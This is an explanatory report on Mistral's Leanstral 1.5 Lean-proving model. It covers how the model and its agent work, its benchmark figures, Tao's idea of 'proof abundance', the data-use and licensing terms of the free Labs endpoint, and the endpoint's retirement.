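# Mistral's "Proof Abundance for All": Free Access to Leanstral 1.5 and the Case for Cheap Formal Verification

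## What Leanstral 1.5 is and how it writes a proof

Leanstral 1.5 is an AI model that writes proofs in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The French company Mistral AI announced it in July 2026 under the title "Proof Abundance for All". It was free to use, and anyone can download its weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mathematicians use Lean to confirm that a theorem is true. Software engineers use it to prove that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what it should do. Both uses are called formal verification.

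The obstacle to writing computer-checked proofs has always been the labour involved. A journal proof skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a proof checked by computer can't leave those gaps. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's own textbook, acknowledges that fully checked proofs usually require far more work from the user than automatic methods do. Leanstral 1.5 is meant to do much of that work.

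### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

Lean is a proof assistant. The user writes a statement and a proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if every inference goes back to definitions, earlier theorems or basic axioms. Leonardo de Moura started the project at Microsoft Research in 2013. Here is a complete theorem with its proof, adapted from *Functional Programming in Lean*, another of Lean's books:

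```lean
theorem onePlusOneIsTwo : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  decide
```

The first line names the theorem and states it. The word `by` starts a list of tactics, which are small programs that each build part of a proof. The tactic `decide` checks whether a concrete statement is true and, if it is, returns the proof. A false statement has no proof to return. In the book's example of trying to prove 1 + 1 = 15 with `rfl`, a one-word proof that works when both sides come out the same, Lean stops with the error "Type mismatch".

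Most theorems take more than one tactic to prove, and the user tracks progress through goals. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the assumptions available at that point. If the goal is "p and q", one tactic splits it into two goals, p and q, and further tactics prove each. According to Lean's chapter on tactics, if the proof ends early, the error message lists the remaining goals. This list is very useful to a language model because it shows how far the attempt got and what is missing.

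Tactics can be long and can contain bugs. Lean guards against this by making every tactic produce a proof term, which is a full record of the proof in Lean's core language. The kernel, a deliberately small program that does nothing else, then checks the proof term. A faulty tactic can therefore waste a user's time, but according to Lean's reference manual it does not threaten the soundness of the system. The same is true of proofs written by a language model, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever or whatever wrote the proof. However, the kernel only checks the proof against the statement as written, so it will accept a valid proof even if the statement doesn't express what the user meant to prove.

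Most people writing proofs in Lean cite results from Mathlib, its main community-built library of mathematics, instead of building up from axioms. According to *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026), Mathlib held more than 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions as of September 2026. The material ranges from undergraduate topics to research mathematics, and the kernel has checked all of it. Because the library is so large, it already contains much of what a new proof needs, but the right result can be hard to find, and the author has to cite it by its exact name.

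### The model

Leanstral 1.5 has 119 billion parameters, of which about 6.5 billion are active for any one token, a token being a word fragment. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that it contains many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. With 128 experts and four in use at a time, it does roughly the computation of a 6.5-billion-parameter model, although all 119 billion parameters have to sit in memory. (The July announcement, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), rounds the active figure down to 6 billion.)

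Leanstral 1.5 has a context window of 256,000 tokens, which is the most text it can take into account at once. The model card, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, recommends using no more than 200,000. For complex requests, it also recommends turning on reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate thinking before it answers.

The July release takes all of this architecture from Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model for chat, reasoning and coding. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026) lists the same 128 experts with four active, the same 119 billion parameters and the same context window. Mistral released Small 4 and the first Leanstral, a Lean specialist from the same family, on the same day in March 2026. Leanstral 1.5 is the March Leanstral with further training, so none of its improvement comes from a larger model size.

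Mistral AI's March announcement, *Leanstral* (2026), describes a specialist model trained to work inside realistic Lean projects, where a proof depends on definitions in a dozen other files and a change in one place can break something elsewhere. Many other proving systems wrap software around a large general model or work on one isolated problem at a time.

### A working session

The user opens a terminal in the folder of a Lean project, starts the company's coding agent, Mistral Vibe, in Lean mode, and types a request, such as to prove a theorem or repair a broken file. Vibe then calls the model in a loop. Each time, the model replies with an action, and Vibe carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Vibe*, the possible actions include reading and editing files, searching the project and running shell commands. By default, Vibe asks for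 the user's approval before it runs a tool. The `--yolo` option turns off this approval step, and the model card includes a warning about it.

These general tools are enough to compile a Lean file and read the errors. Mistral also recommends a free add-on, Dressler's *lean-lsp-mcp* (2025), which connects the agent to Lean's language server, the background program that gives an editor live error messages and goals. Any coding agent can use the add-on, but Mistral trained the March Leanstral specifically to work with it. The add-on's documentation gives sample outputs for a small combinatorics theorem. These show the kind of text the model receives, though they don't come from a recorded Leanstral run.

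The theorem concerns a finite set S with n elements and a collection P of its subsets. Any two members of P overlap, and adding any other subset of S to P would break this property. The claim is that P contains exactly half of the subsets of S, or 2^(n − 1).

The agent begins by reading the file and requesting the goal at the line where the proof stands. Back comes a list of everything established so far. Two entries carry most of the weight: if a subset is in P, its complement (everything in S outside it) is not, and if a subset is not in P, its complement is. Below the list, after the symbol ⊢, stands what remains to prove:

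```lean
⊢ P.card = 2 ^ (Fintype.card S - 1)
```

A mathematician would call this nearly done, because each subset pairs with its complement and P contains exactly one subset from each pair. Lean still requires the counting argument to be written out in full.

Next the agent tries some tactics. One tool runs several candidates at the same point and reports what each would do, without adding any of them to the file. In the sample, the first of two candidates tries to rewrite the goal with a lemma called `Nat.pow_sub`, but Lean returns "unknown constant" because no lemma of that name is available. Language models easily produce names that follow the library's conventions but don't exist, so the add-on includes several ways to search, such as by a description in ordinary English, by the shape of a formula or by the current goal. The second candidate, `by_contra`, runs without error and starts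 a proof by contradiction. It adds the assumption that P does not have the stated size and changes the goal to `False`, so the agent must now derive a contradiction.

The agent writes the more promising step into the file and has Lean check it again. Lean reports errors with a line and column number and a short message such as "simp made no progress", meaning the simplification tactic found nothing to simplify. The agent keeps revising and rechecking until the goal display shows "no goals".

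Lean has a placeholder called `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it and makes Lean print a warning. In longer proofs, a person or machine can use it to outline the argument, check that the steps would fit together, and then replace the placeholders with proofs one at a time. A file that compiles with a `sorry` in it is unfinished, and one of the add-on's tools reports whether a theorem still depends on one.

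Mistral's March announcement describes a session in which Leanstral worked on a question from the Proof Assistants Stack Exchange. A user's script had stopped compiling under a version of Lean newer than the model's training data. Leanstral wrote test code that reproduced the failure and traced it to a line that used the keyword `def` to give an existing type a new name. Lean does not automatically expand a name defined that way, so the rewriting tactic could not find the pattern it needed. Replacing `def` with `abbrev`, which lets Lean expand the name automatically, repaired the script. Mistral chose this example for a product launch, and it does not show how often such sessions succeed. It does illustrate Leanstral's method of running an experiment in Lean before proposing a fix.

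File contents, error messages, goal listings and the model's own reasoning accumulate in the context window, and a hard proof fills it many times over. Vibe handles this by compaction, which means that when the conversation reaches a set length, Vibe instructs the model to summarise it and work continues from the summary. *Compaction*, a page in the documentation for a different coding agent, Kiro, describes the aim as keeping goals, decisions and progress while shortening the wordy middle of the conversation. For users who run Leanstral 1.5 on their own server, Mistral's sample settings trigger compaction at 168,000 tokens, well short of the recommended maximum.

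A summary can omit something the agent needs later, such as why an approach failed, and the agent may then try that approach again. The proof itself is safer because it is saved in files on disk, and Lean can regenerate the current errors and goals at any time. In the longest run Mistral reports, a proof about the running time of a data structure, the model used more than 2.7 million tokens and its context was compacted 22 times.

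Mistral trained the model on this same kind of work. After further general training and a stage of learning from examples, Leanstral 1.5 went through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. Mistral names two environments. In the first, the model receives a theorem statement and must prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, reads the compiler's response and tries again until it succeeds or uses up its budget. In the second, it works in a project folder with files, shell commands and the language server, on tasks long enough to need several compactions. A version of the checking tool SafeVerify then inspects the final result.

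### Counting attempts and tokens

Leanstral 1.5's sampling involves chance, so a second attempt at a theorem may succeed where the first failed. Benchmark results therefore include the number of attempts allowed. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model proves three of ten theorems on the first attempt and six within four attempts, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@4 is 60%.

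A high pass@k is more useful in Lean than in the many fields where somebody has to pick out the one good answer. Lean's kernel checks each attempt, so failed ones waste only computing time.

How much the extra attempts help depends on the problems. On FLTEval, which Mistral built from real contributions to a project that is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, the March Leanstral scored 21.9 with one attempt, 26.3 with two, 29.3 with four, 31.0 with eight and 31.9 with sixteen. If every attempt at every problem had an independent 20% chance of success, eight attempts would solve about 83% of the problems (1 − 0.8⁸). The actual gains are smaller and level off because the model solves some tasks on almost any attempt and others on none, so repetition helps only with those in between.

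The second quantity is the token budget, the maximum amount of text the model may process in one attempt. At a budget of 200,000 tokens, eight attempts can use up to 1.6 million tokens per problem. Leanstral 1.5's results depend heavily on this limit. The table shows Mistral AI's results on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition, with eight attempts per problem. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

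| Token budget per attempt | Problems solved (of 672) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 | 7% |
| 200,000 | 244 | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 493 | 73% |
| 4,000,000 | 587 | 87% |

With the same number of attempts, the same model goes from solving almost nothing to solving most of the set as its token budget increases. A pass@8 figure therefore means little without the token budget. At the top setting, eight full attempts could use 32 million tokens on one problem, although an attempt stops once it finds a proof.

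The announcement does not say how it counts tokens toward these budgets. Each time an agent calls a model, it resends the accumulated conversation, and Vibe's own session limit counts that input as well as the model's output. Counted that way, an agent with 150,000 tokens of context would use up 4 million tokens in fewer than 27 calls. In the long run, 22 compactions divided 2.7 million tokens into 23 stretches averaging about 117,000 each, less than a full context window. That average is consistent with counting each piece of text once and hard to reconcile with counting the whole conversation again at every call.

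## Where the phrase "proof abundance" comes from and what Mistral promises with it

Mathematicians had been using the phrase "proof abundance" for about two months, mostly as a warning, when Mistral headed its July announcement "Proof Abundance for All". The phrase's best-known source is Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner at the University of California, Los Angeles. In spring 2026 Tao wrote on the social network Mastodon that mathematics was passing "from an era of proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance", and warned in the same sentence that the field's infrastructure and culture had not yet adapted.

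### Tao's statement

Tao wrote the post around the same time as his keynote at Stanford in early May. In both, he describes a backlog of about twenty unassessed proofs on one website and connects it with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. The idea is a little older than the phrase. In March, OpenAI's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026) summarised Tao's view that as AI makes routine problem-solving easier, the ability to pick good problems, organise the work and check the results becomes scarce.

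Tao's keynote, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, explains the phrase by comparing mathematics with other sciences. Many fields once struggled to get data and now have huge amounts of it. Tao's example is genetics, which new gene sequencing methods transformed. He argued that proofs have been scarce in mathematics for millennia and that a similar change is now beginning. He meant that the ability to generate proofs has far outpaced the rest of mathematics, not that every problem has become solvable.

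The comparison has a limit, mentioned elsewhere in the talk, because a single wrong key step invalidates a proof, while one slightly inaccurate measurement does little harm in most sciences. Large numbers of proofs therefore need much closer checking than large amounts of data before anyone can build on them.

### Generation, verification and digestion

Tao divides solving a problem into three stages. Generation is finding a complete proof. Verification is making sure it has no errors. Digestion is understanding the main ideas, connecting them to earlier work, seeing how one might have found the proof oneself, and working out which new questions it raises. Over the years, digestion can make a proof simple enough to teach in a graduate class.

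Until about 2025, people did most of the work at all three stages, and the stages were about equally hard. Someone who spent months finding a proof had usually put in enough effort to check and understand it, so mathematicians could reward the first stage and trust that the other two would follow. Now AI speeds up generation and software such as Lean speeds up verification, but Tao says digestion "has not budged".

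The trouble is that claimed proofs arrive faster than volunteers can assess them. If volunteers can assess two a week and five arrive, the backlog grows by three a week, and a better proof generator only makes it grow faster. Tao calls this "proof indigestion" and an "impedance mismatch", an electrical engineering term for connected parts that don't suit each other. He also compares it to putting faster cars on streets laid out before the automobile, which doesn't help the streets carry more traffic and may make them carry less.

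Tao's main evidence was a website that collects about a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its list of AI-assisted solutions awaiting assessment used to hold one or two entries, but that spring it held nearly twenty. In a typical submission, the sender reported that a draft had passed several AI checks, admitted to not having time to check it in detail, and asked others to look at it. Tao sees an incentive gap, because whoever has a proof first gets the credit while someone else has to clean it up. He had seen an earlier sign of the problem in First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians set AI systems ten problems from their own research. The challenge produced more plausible solutions than experts or software could readily check.

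On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released over 700 research papers at once, which is stronger evidence for a change of era than the earlier twenty drafts on one website. The mathematician Frank Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls the release a watershed and finds tremendous ideas in it. He also calls the writing atrocious, complains that the papers break the field's rules on giving credit, and notes that some of them are wrong. His complaints are very close to the indigestion Tao had described in May.

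Even a correct proof can be hard to digest. An AI-generated solution to Erdős problem 1196 ran to about ten pages, and one of its key lemmas was Mertens's theorem, a well-known result about prime numbers. The solution stated and proved the theorem without naming it, as if it were a core part of the argument. A human author would have cited it in half a sentence, and readers would have known to look for the new idea elsewhere.

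Tao considers a solution finished when someone can give a talk about it and take questions. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) also highlighted this remark from the keynote. By this test, a proof that an AI system has generated and Lean has verified is two-thirds finished, because someone must still be able to explain it.

At Stanford, Tao considered a rule that nobody need look at an AI-generated solution until it comes with a Lean certificate, a version that Lean has checked. He thought this would only partly help, because people would eventually face a flood of formally checked proofs that they still had to digest. On this view, a free model that writes Lean proofs, such as Leanstral 1.5, helps verification keep up with generation but leaves people further behind in digesting the verified proofs.

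Tao does welcome large numbers of proofs when nobody needs to digest each one. In 2024 he started a project to determine which of about 4,000 laws of algebra imply which others, some 22 million questions. Contributors settled them within three months and formalised the answers in Lean. Older automatic provers handled about 95% of them, and roughly a hundred hard cases needed people. For such work, Tao advises using the cheapest tools first and saving frontier AI models and human experts for what is left.

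In August, Tao (2026) extended the chain in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. After generation and verification, he adds a readable write-up, acceptance by other mathematicians, and absorption into the textbooks. He expects proofs to pile up all along this chain unless policy and culture change, and he calls the result "proof abundance". In his October slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) describes solving problems as a stand-in for more valuable long-term goals. He says the stand-in worked while proofs were scarce but has now become misleading.

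### Mistral's title

Mistral AI used the phrase "Proof Abundance" in the title of its July announcement but not in the body. The body does not define the phrase, mention scarcity or digestion, or credit Tao or anyone else.

Mistral could have taken the phrase from Tao, since his post and keynote were public well before July. Others had already picked it up. Panidapu asks what becomes scarce "in an age of proof abundance" in the subtitle of *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student's essay about the Stanford meeting that dates from within days of a mathematical result OpenAI announced in May. A team building a Lean prover would probably follow such discussions. But both words are ordinary, and a company selling a cheap prover could have combined them by itself. There is no direct evidence that Mistral borrowed the phrase.

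In any case, shared vocabulary is weak evidence of borrowing. In its March announcement of the first Leanstral, Mistral AI called manual checking "the primary impedance of engineering velocity". Tao's post about an impedance mismatch came weeks later, but no one would conclude from this that he got the word from Mistral.

Other writers did name their source that summer. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), about turning a probability textbook into Lean, credits Tao with the idea of a move from scarcity to abundance and lists the bottlenecks he expects. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, quotes the sentence from Tao's slides, including its condition that policy and culture stay as they are.

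Given the text below Mistral's title, "abundance" most naturally refers to the low cost per problem that Mistral reports, and "for All" to the free access and open licence. Unlike Tao, who was describing the condition of a whole field, Mistral was describing something it had to offer.

### From "trustworthy vibe-coding" to "accessible"

The March announcement made a fuller argument, and its title called Leanstral a foundation for "trustworthy vibe-coding". Vibe-coding means telling an AI system in plain language what a program should do and accepting the code with little or no reading. Mistral argued that AI agents write code quickly, but that in frontier mathematics or critical software somebody still has to check the output. It called this human review "a scaling bottleneck" because it takes time and rare expertise. Mistral proposed an agent that writes the code and also proves that it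 meets a strict specification, so that people state what they want instead of debugging what a machine wrote.

One of the March examples shows the idea on a very small scale. Mistral gave Leanstral the definitions of a small programming language, taken from Princeton course material and written for another proof assistant, Rocq. Leanstral translated them into Lean. It then proved properties of programs in that language, given only the statements to prove. One program, far simpler than critical software, has a single instruction that adds 2 to a variable X. The theorem is that if X is n before the program runs, it is n + 2 afterwards. Someone who trusts Lean and the definitions only has to read that statement, not the proof.

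Mistral in March and Tao in May addressed much the same problem, that machines produce work faster than people can check it. They differ on what remains once the checking is automatic. Tao thinks the most important stage is still to come. A software engineer, however, may have little left to do, because a proof that a program never crashes is useful even if nobody understands it, provided that the specification is right. Tao's warning therefore applies much more to mathematics than to software.

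The July announcement omits the argument about human review and uses the word "vibe" only in the name of Mistral's coding agent. It opens with benchmark results, most of them in mathematics. Mistral says the model makes formal verification "more powerful and accessible than ever" and that its results show rigorous methods can be "practical for real-world use". Users can ask it to "tackle a theorem, debug a proof, or contribute to a repository". Mistral had already stressed work in real repositories in March, but its emphasis had since moved from why people need proofs to how easily they can get them.

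The human's role changed as well. In March, Mistral's plan was for people to dictate what they wanted. In the July announcement's main software example, a search for bugs in existing code, Leanstral instead infers what the programmer intended and writes the properties to be proved. This saves a great deal of work, but Lean's kernel can't catch a wrong guess about the programmer's intention.

Mistral also changed how it described the free access. In March it offered a "free/near-free" endpoint (the address at which other programs can call the model) for a limited period, saying it wanted feedback and usage data for its next models. In July it offered "a free API endpoint" without mentioning a time limit or a reason.

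### Five claims

Mistral doesn't set out its promises as a list, but the two announcements contain five that evidence can support or refute.

1. Leanstral 1.5 is free to use. Mistral says that anyone can get a key and call the model without paying. Whether this amounts to proofs "for all" depends on who can sign up, how much they can use, what Mistral does with their data, and how long the offer lasts.

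2. It is free to own. In March Mistral told readers to "Own the Weights" and run the model on their own machines, and the July release carries the same Apache 2.0 licence. This claim has a legal half, about what the licence permits, and a practical half, about who has the hardware for a model with 119 billion parameters.

3. It is cheap per proof. Mistral reports a cost per benchmark problem far below that of a rival prover with a similar score. The fair measure is the cost of a finished proof, which has to include the failed attempts and the price of running the model once free access ends.

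4. It is useful to mathematicians. High scores on competition problems would not be enough to establish this. Leanstral would have to produce proofs that people working on real Lean projects want to keep, and, by Tao's standard, proofs that somebody can explain.

5. It is useful to software engineers. The model would have to prove properties that matter about programs people actually use, or find real bugs in them without burying them in false alarms.

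## The free Labs endpoint: conditions, data use and retirement

Mistral served Leanstral 1.5 for free from 30 June to 30 September 2026 under Labs, a programme for experimental models. The Labs terms let the company train on what users sent and change a model without telling them. The July announcement doesn't mention Labs. Users would have seen the name in the documentation, or on a switch labelled "Enable Labs models" while setting up an account.

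### The Labs stage

Mistral sorts the models on its API into stages. Its *Model lifecycle policy* describes Labs models as experimental releases for collecting feedback before the company commits to a production model. Models close to completion go into Public Preview, and stable ones into General Availability.

| | Labs | Public Preview | General Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Experiments and feedback | Public launch of a near-final model | Production use |
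| Price | Free | Same rate as General Availability | Standard rate |
| Silent updates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice before retirement | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |

In a silent update, Mistral changes the model without changing its name. Customers who need consistent behaviour can request a General Availability model by its exact version number and get the same model until Mistral retires it, but Labs users have no such guarantee.

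Later changes to the model hardly matter for a finished proof, which still passes under the same versions of Lean and Mathlib. Silent updates are a bigger problem for anyone measuring the model's performance. If a researcher's success rate rises from 40% in July to 50% in August, the cause could be a better prompt or a changed model, and the researcher can't tell which from the endpoint's name. A downloaded copy of the weights avoids this problem because it stays the same.

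The policy also gives Labs users no way to opt out of data collection. Mistral AI's programme page, *Labs*, describes the models as "available for a limited amount of time" and invites comments on Discord and Reddit. Mistral asks companies that want a Labs model for business use to get in touch.

### Getting access

Mistral AI's model card lists the set-up steps. A new user signed up for a Mistral account and could stay on the free plan. They then turned on "Enable Labs models" in the account's privacy settings and created an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to Mistral's servers. Finally, they installed Vibe, gave it the key, typed `/leanstall` to add Leanstral, and restarted Vibe with `vibe --agent lean`.

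Turning on experimental models was largely a decision about data, so it made sense for the switch to be among the privacy settings.

Mistral AI called the endpoint `leanstral-1-5` in the July announcement and `labs-leanstral-1-5` in the documentation. Most users didn't have to choose between the names because Vibe's set-up was automatic. Under Mistral's contract, the `labs-` prefix identifies the models to which the Labs conditions apply.

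Mistral AI's launch-day documentation page listed the price as $0 but did not state a usage limit. It is therefore unclear how much work a free account could do before Mistral slowed or blocked its requests. This matters in practice because Leanstral 1.5 achieved its best benchmark score when allowed up to 4 million tokens per attempt.

### Who was allowed to use it

In March, Mistral had called the first Leanstral "available today for everyone to use", but its Commercial Terms restrict Labs models to professional use by Mistral's commercial customers. *Labs Models Training Opt-Out Carve-Out* quotes the clause from a copy of the terms saved on 11 May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' legal terms and records changes to them.

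A software company clearly qualifies. A university mathematician probably does too, since proving theorems is their job. It is less clear whether someone on a free personal account counts as a commercial customer. The wording does not cover someone who proves theorems as a hobby.

Mistral added a second restriction while Leanstral 1.5 was still running. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Terms of Service* (2026), new consumer terms took effect on 5 August for people outside the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The earlier terms let consumers use the API for personal needs, but the new ones reserve it for business customers.

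There is no sign that Mistral enforced either rule against individual Leanstral users. Its set-up steps include no check of the user's profession or business. Almost anyone could probably get access to the endpoint, as "For All" suggests, but a hobbyist who did so had no clear contractual right to use it.

### What Mistral received

Vibe and Lean run on the user's computer, and only the model runs on Mistral's servers. With each call, Vibe therefore sends Mistral the conversation so far, including the contents of any files it has opened. Mistral also has the model's replies, because its servers produce them.

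Files that Vibe never opens stay on the user's machine. But the agent decides what to read as it works, so a user who asks for one lemma can't know in advance which other files will go to Mistral. Leaving Vibe's approval step on gives the user some control.

In March, Mistral AI said the purpose of the free endpoint was to gather "realistic feedback and observability data". It did not define observability data, but in software the term usually means records of what a system did while people were using it, such as requests, actions, errors and timings.

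Such records would be particularly useful for training a Lean model. Each session contains a realistic problem, a series of attempts, and the compiler's check of each one, so no one has to judge the attempts by hand, as they would a chatbot's answers about history. Mistral used similar material for the model's reinforcement learning. It has not disclosed how much data it collected through the endpoint or whether it has trained on any of it.

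### What the terms allowed

The May clause let Mistral train its models on the data customers sent to Labs models and the output they received. Customers' opt-outs for other Mistral products did not carry over. In the clause, Mistral advised anyone who objected to training: "do not use Labs Models".

In a separate clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs*, Mistral promised not to train on business customers' data except in listed cases, including the use of Labs models. In those cases the customer gave Mistral a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide" licence to train on the material without payment. The licence covered training only, so it did not let Mistral publish a customer's proof. But the customer could not withdraw it, even by closing the account.

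Mistral's general help pages could easily have misled Leanstral users, because its ordinary API handles data differently from the Labs endpoint. Mistral AI's *Privacy* states that data sent through the API "isn't used for model training". Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?* is more qualified, saying that the company may train on data from the API's free mode but that users can opt out at any time. According to Mistral AI's *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used*, they do this by turning off a switch in the privacy menu. A Leanstral user could have turned off that switch and still been supplying training data through the Labs endpoint.

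Mistral revised the Commercial Terms on 5 August, five weeks into the free period. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026) reports that the revision extended the Labs clause to "Labs or Preview Models" and added "access to data" and "coding environment" to the definition of customer data. The second change looks relevant to a coding agent, which has access to a project's folders and tools as well as the text a user types. The report is good evidence that the clause changed but weaker evidence of the exact wording, because it is a language model's summary of the new document and no person had checked the summary.

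The terms changed again on 25 September. ConductAtlas reports that customers could previously object to a material change and keep the old terms for up to a year, but now generally have to accept the new terms or stop using the service. This made little difference to Leanstral users because the endpoint had only five days left before retirement.

The same version caps each side's liability at the amount the customer paid Mistral in the previous twelve months, which is zero for someone who had used only the free endpoint. According to the August summary, Mistral had also removed an exception to the cap for breaches of confidentiality. If Mistral had leaked such a user's unpublished work, the user could have expected little or no compensation under the contract, to the extent that courts upheld the cap.

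How much a user gives away depends on the work. Someone contributing to Mathlib or another public Lean project gives away very little, because the files are already online and the finished proof soon will be. A mathematician formalising an unpublished argument gives away more, and a company with confidential code gives away even more. European data protection law includes a right to have personal data erased, but a lemma or a sorting function usually isn't personal data.

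### Whether zero data retention was a way out

The May clause let Mistral train on Labs data "unless you have activated zero data retention", a setting under which the company does not keep a customer's inputs and outputs after returning the response. The lifecycle policy has no opt-out for Labs models.

The two could in principle both be true. Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* describes separate controls for whether Mistral keeps the data and whether it may use the data to improve its models. A customer with no training opt-out could still be safe if Mistral kept nothing to train on. But as of November 2026, zero data retention does not cover Labs models. Mistral's page applies the setting to supported endpoints "across models, except Labs and Public Preview models".

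Few Leanstral users could have got zero data retention anyway. Mistral offers it only to customers on pay-as-you-go billing, so the free plan is excluded. Mistral AI's *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?* adds that customers must apply and give legitimate reasons, and that Mistral approves or refuses requests at its discretion. ConductAtlas advised readers to switch on zero data retention in a Labs section of Mistral's console, but Mistral's instructions don't mention this switch.

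The contract's terms between July and September are less clear. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the August terms, Mistral trains on Labs data regardless of a customer's retention settings elsewhere. According to its summary of the September terms, zero data retention prevents that training. A language model wrote both summaries, and they can't both fully describe the rule unless Mistral restored the exception within seven weeks. The old wording may have stayed in the contract after zero data retention stopped covering Labs models, or zero data retention may never have covered them.

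A paying customer whose request was approved might therefore have been able to argue that Mistral could not train on their Leanstral sessions. For all other users, the safer assumption is that it could.

Separately from any use in training, Mistral keeps API inputs and outputs for 30 days to monitor for abuse unless zero data retention is active, according to ConductAtlas' *Data Retention*. This does not guarantee that a Leanstral user's data will be gone after 30 days, since the training licence has no end date.

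### From release to retirement

The main dates, all in 2026, are these.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 March | Mistral releases the first Leanstral as a Labs model |
| 30 June | Mistral retires the first Leanstral and lists Leanstral 1.5 at $0 |
| 2 July | Mistral announces Leanstral 1.5 as "Proof Abundance for All" |
| 5 August | Revised consumer and commercial terms take effect |
| 25 September | Commercial terms change again |
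| 29 September | Mistral marks Leanstral 1.5 as deprecated, meaning due for retirement |
| 30 September | Mistral retires Leanstral 1.5 |

The free endpoint thus closed 90 days after the announcement. The first Leanstral had lasted slightly longer, 106 days.

It is uncertain whether users knew the closing date from the start. In the 30 June entry of its *Changelog*, Mistral AI introduces Leanstral 1.5 and writes that it "will be retired on September 30, 2026", but this wording comes from a copy made in November. No other model release in the changelog, which goes back to January 2024, comes with a retirement date. Mistral may have planned a fixed three-month trial from the beginning, or it may have edited the entry later to add the date.

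Neither the launch-day documentation page nor the announcement gives a retirement date. In August, Mistral AI's legal register still listed Leanstral 1.5 as active, with no retirement date. This doesn't show that the endpoint was still open, because the register also listed the March model as active more than a month after that model's endpoint had closed.

Whether Mistral kept to its rule of one month's notice for Labs models depends on when it added the retirement date to the June entry. If the date was there from the start, users had three months' notice, though only those who read the changelog would have known. If Mistral added it during September, it broke the rule unless it had also told users some other way. The formal deprecation entry came on 29 September, one day before the endpoint closed.

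On the same day, Mistral marked a document-reading model, OCR 4.0, as deprecated, also with retirement the next day. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was deprecated at the same time, got until 31 October. The shortest notice period in Mistral's policy is a month, so either Mistral sometimes records a deprecation long after announcing it, or it doesn't always follow its policy. In both cases, someone relying on the changelog's deprecation notices would have had one day to finish a proof.

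Mistral directed OCR 4.0 users to OCR 4.1 at the same price and GLM 5.2 users to GLM 5.3, but it named no replacement for Leanstral 1.5. In June, by contrast, it had told users of the first Leanstral to move to version 1.5, and Vibe was supposed to switch them automatically.

Mistral did not turn the free endpoint into a paid one either, although it had done something similar with its coding model Devstral 2, which it released in December 2025 and moved to paid API access seven weeks later. The changelog lists no paid option for Leanstral users who wanted to keep a hosted model.

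### Version 1.5.1

Opper, a website that sells access to many companies' models through a single account, suggests that a newer version exists. Its page *Labs Leanstral 1.5.1* describes a point release that replaces the original 1.5 endpoint and includes later refinements. The page doesn't specify the refinements, give a release date or cite a source. Opper also uses the heading "1.5.1" for its page on `labs-leanstral-1-5`, the ordinary endpoint, which suggests a labelling mistake. Neither version was available through Opper.

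Mistral has not confirmed a version 1.5.1. Its changelog has no such entry up to 22 October, and its November list of Labs models, which includes retired ones, goes no higher than 1.5. The Labs rules allow unannounced updates, so Mistral could have changed the model during the summer, but Opper's page is not enough to show that it did.

### What works in December 2026

Under Mistral's lifecycle policy, a request to a retired endpoint fails with a 404 (not found) error. A new user can still create an account and a key, but the key no longer gives access to Leanstral 1.5. Mistral lists no successor for Lean in its changelog up to 22 October or in its November Labs list.

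People can still check proofs they wrote with the free endpoint after its retirement, because checking requires only Lean and the libraries the proofs use. Mistral also keeps its permission to train on the sessions that produced those proofs.

The model remains available as a download. Vibe can connect to a copy running on the user's own server, and the model card includes the necessary settings. Self-hosting is therefore the way to keep using Leanstral 1.5 after Mistral retires the endpoint. It also keeps the user's files away from Mistral, but the user has to supply the hardware.

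## The Apache 2.0 licence and what it takes to run the model yourself

The Leanstral 1.5 weights come under the Apache License 2.0, a standard software licence from 2004. Anyone who downloads them may keep using them indefinitely, including commercially, without paying a fee. Finding a computer that can hold the model is harder, because the weights alone take up about 119 GB of memory.

### What the licence allows

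The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy Leanstral 1.5, change it, and share or sell the original or the changed version. A company could train the model further on its own Lean files and sell access to the result without publishing the new weights. The full text of the licence is in SPDX's public catalogue of software licences, under *Apache License 2.0* (2004).

The conditions apply only to people who pass the model on. They must:

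- include a copy of the licence;
- put a notice on any file they changed, saying that they changed it;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices;
- pass on the credits in the release's NOTICE file, if it has one.

The notice on a changed file doesn't have to describe the change. Sellers may use Mistral's product names only to explain where the model came from. The licence does not mention the text a model produces, so it puts no conditions on proofs Leanstral writes.

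The licence also gives users permission to use any Mistral patent that the model itself would otherwise infringe, so Mistral can't give the model away and then charge for the patent. A user who sues anyone for patent infringement over Leanstral loses this permission on the day of filing, but keeps the permission to copy the model. The licence can't protect users from other companies' patents.

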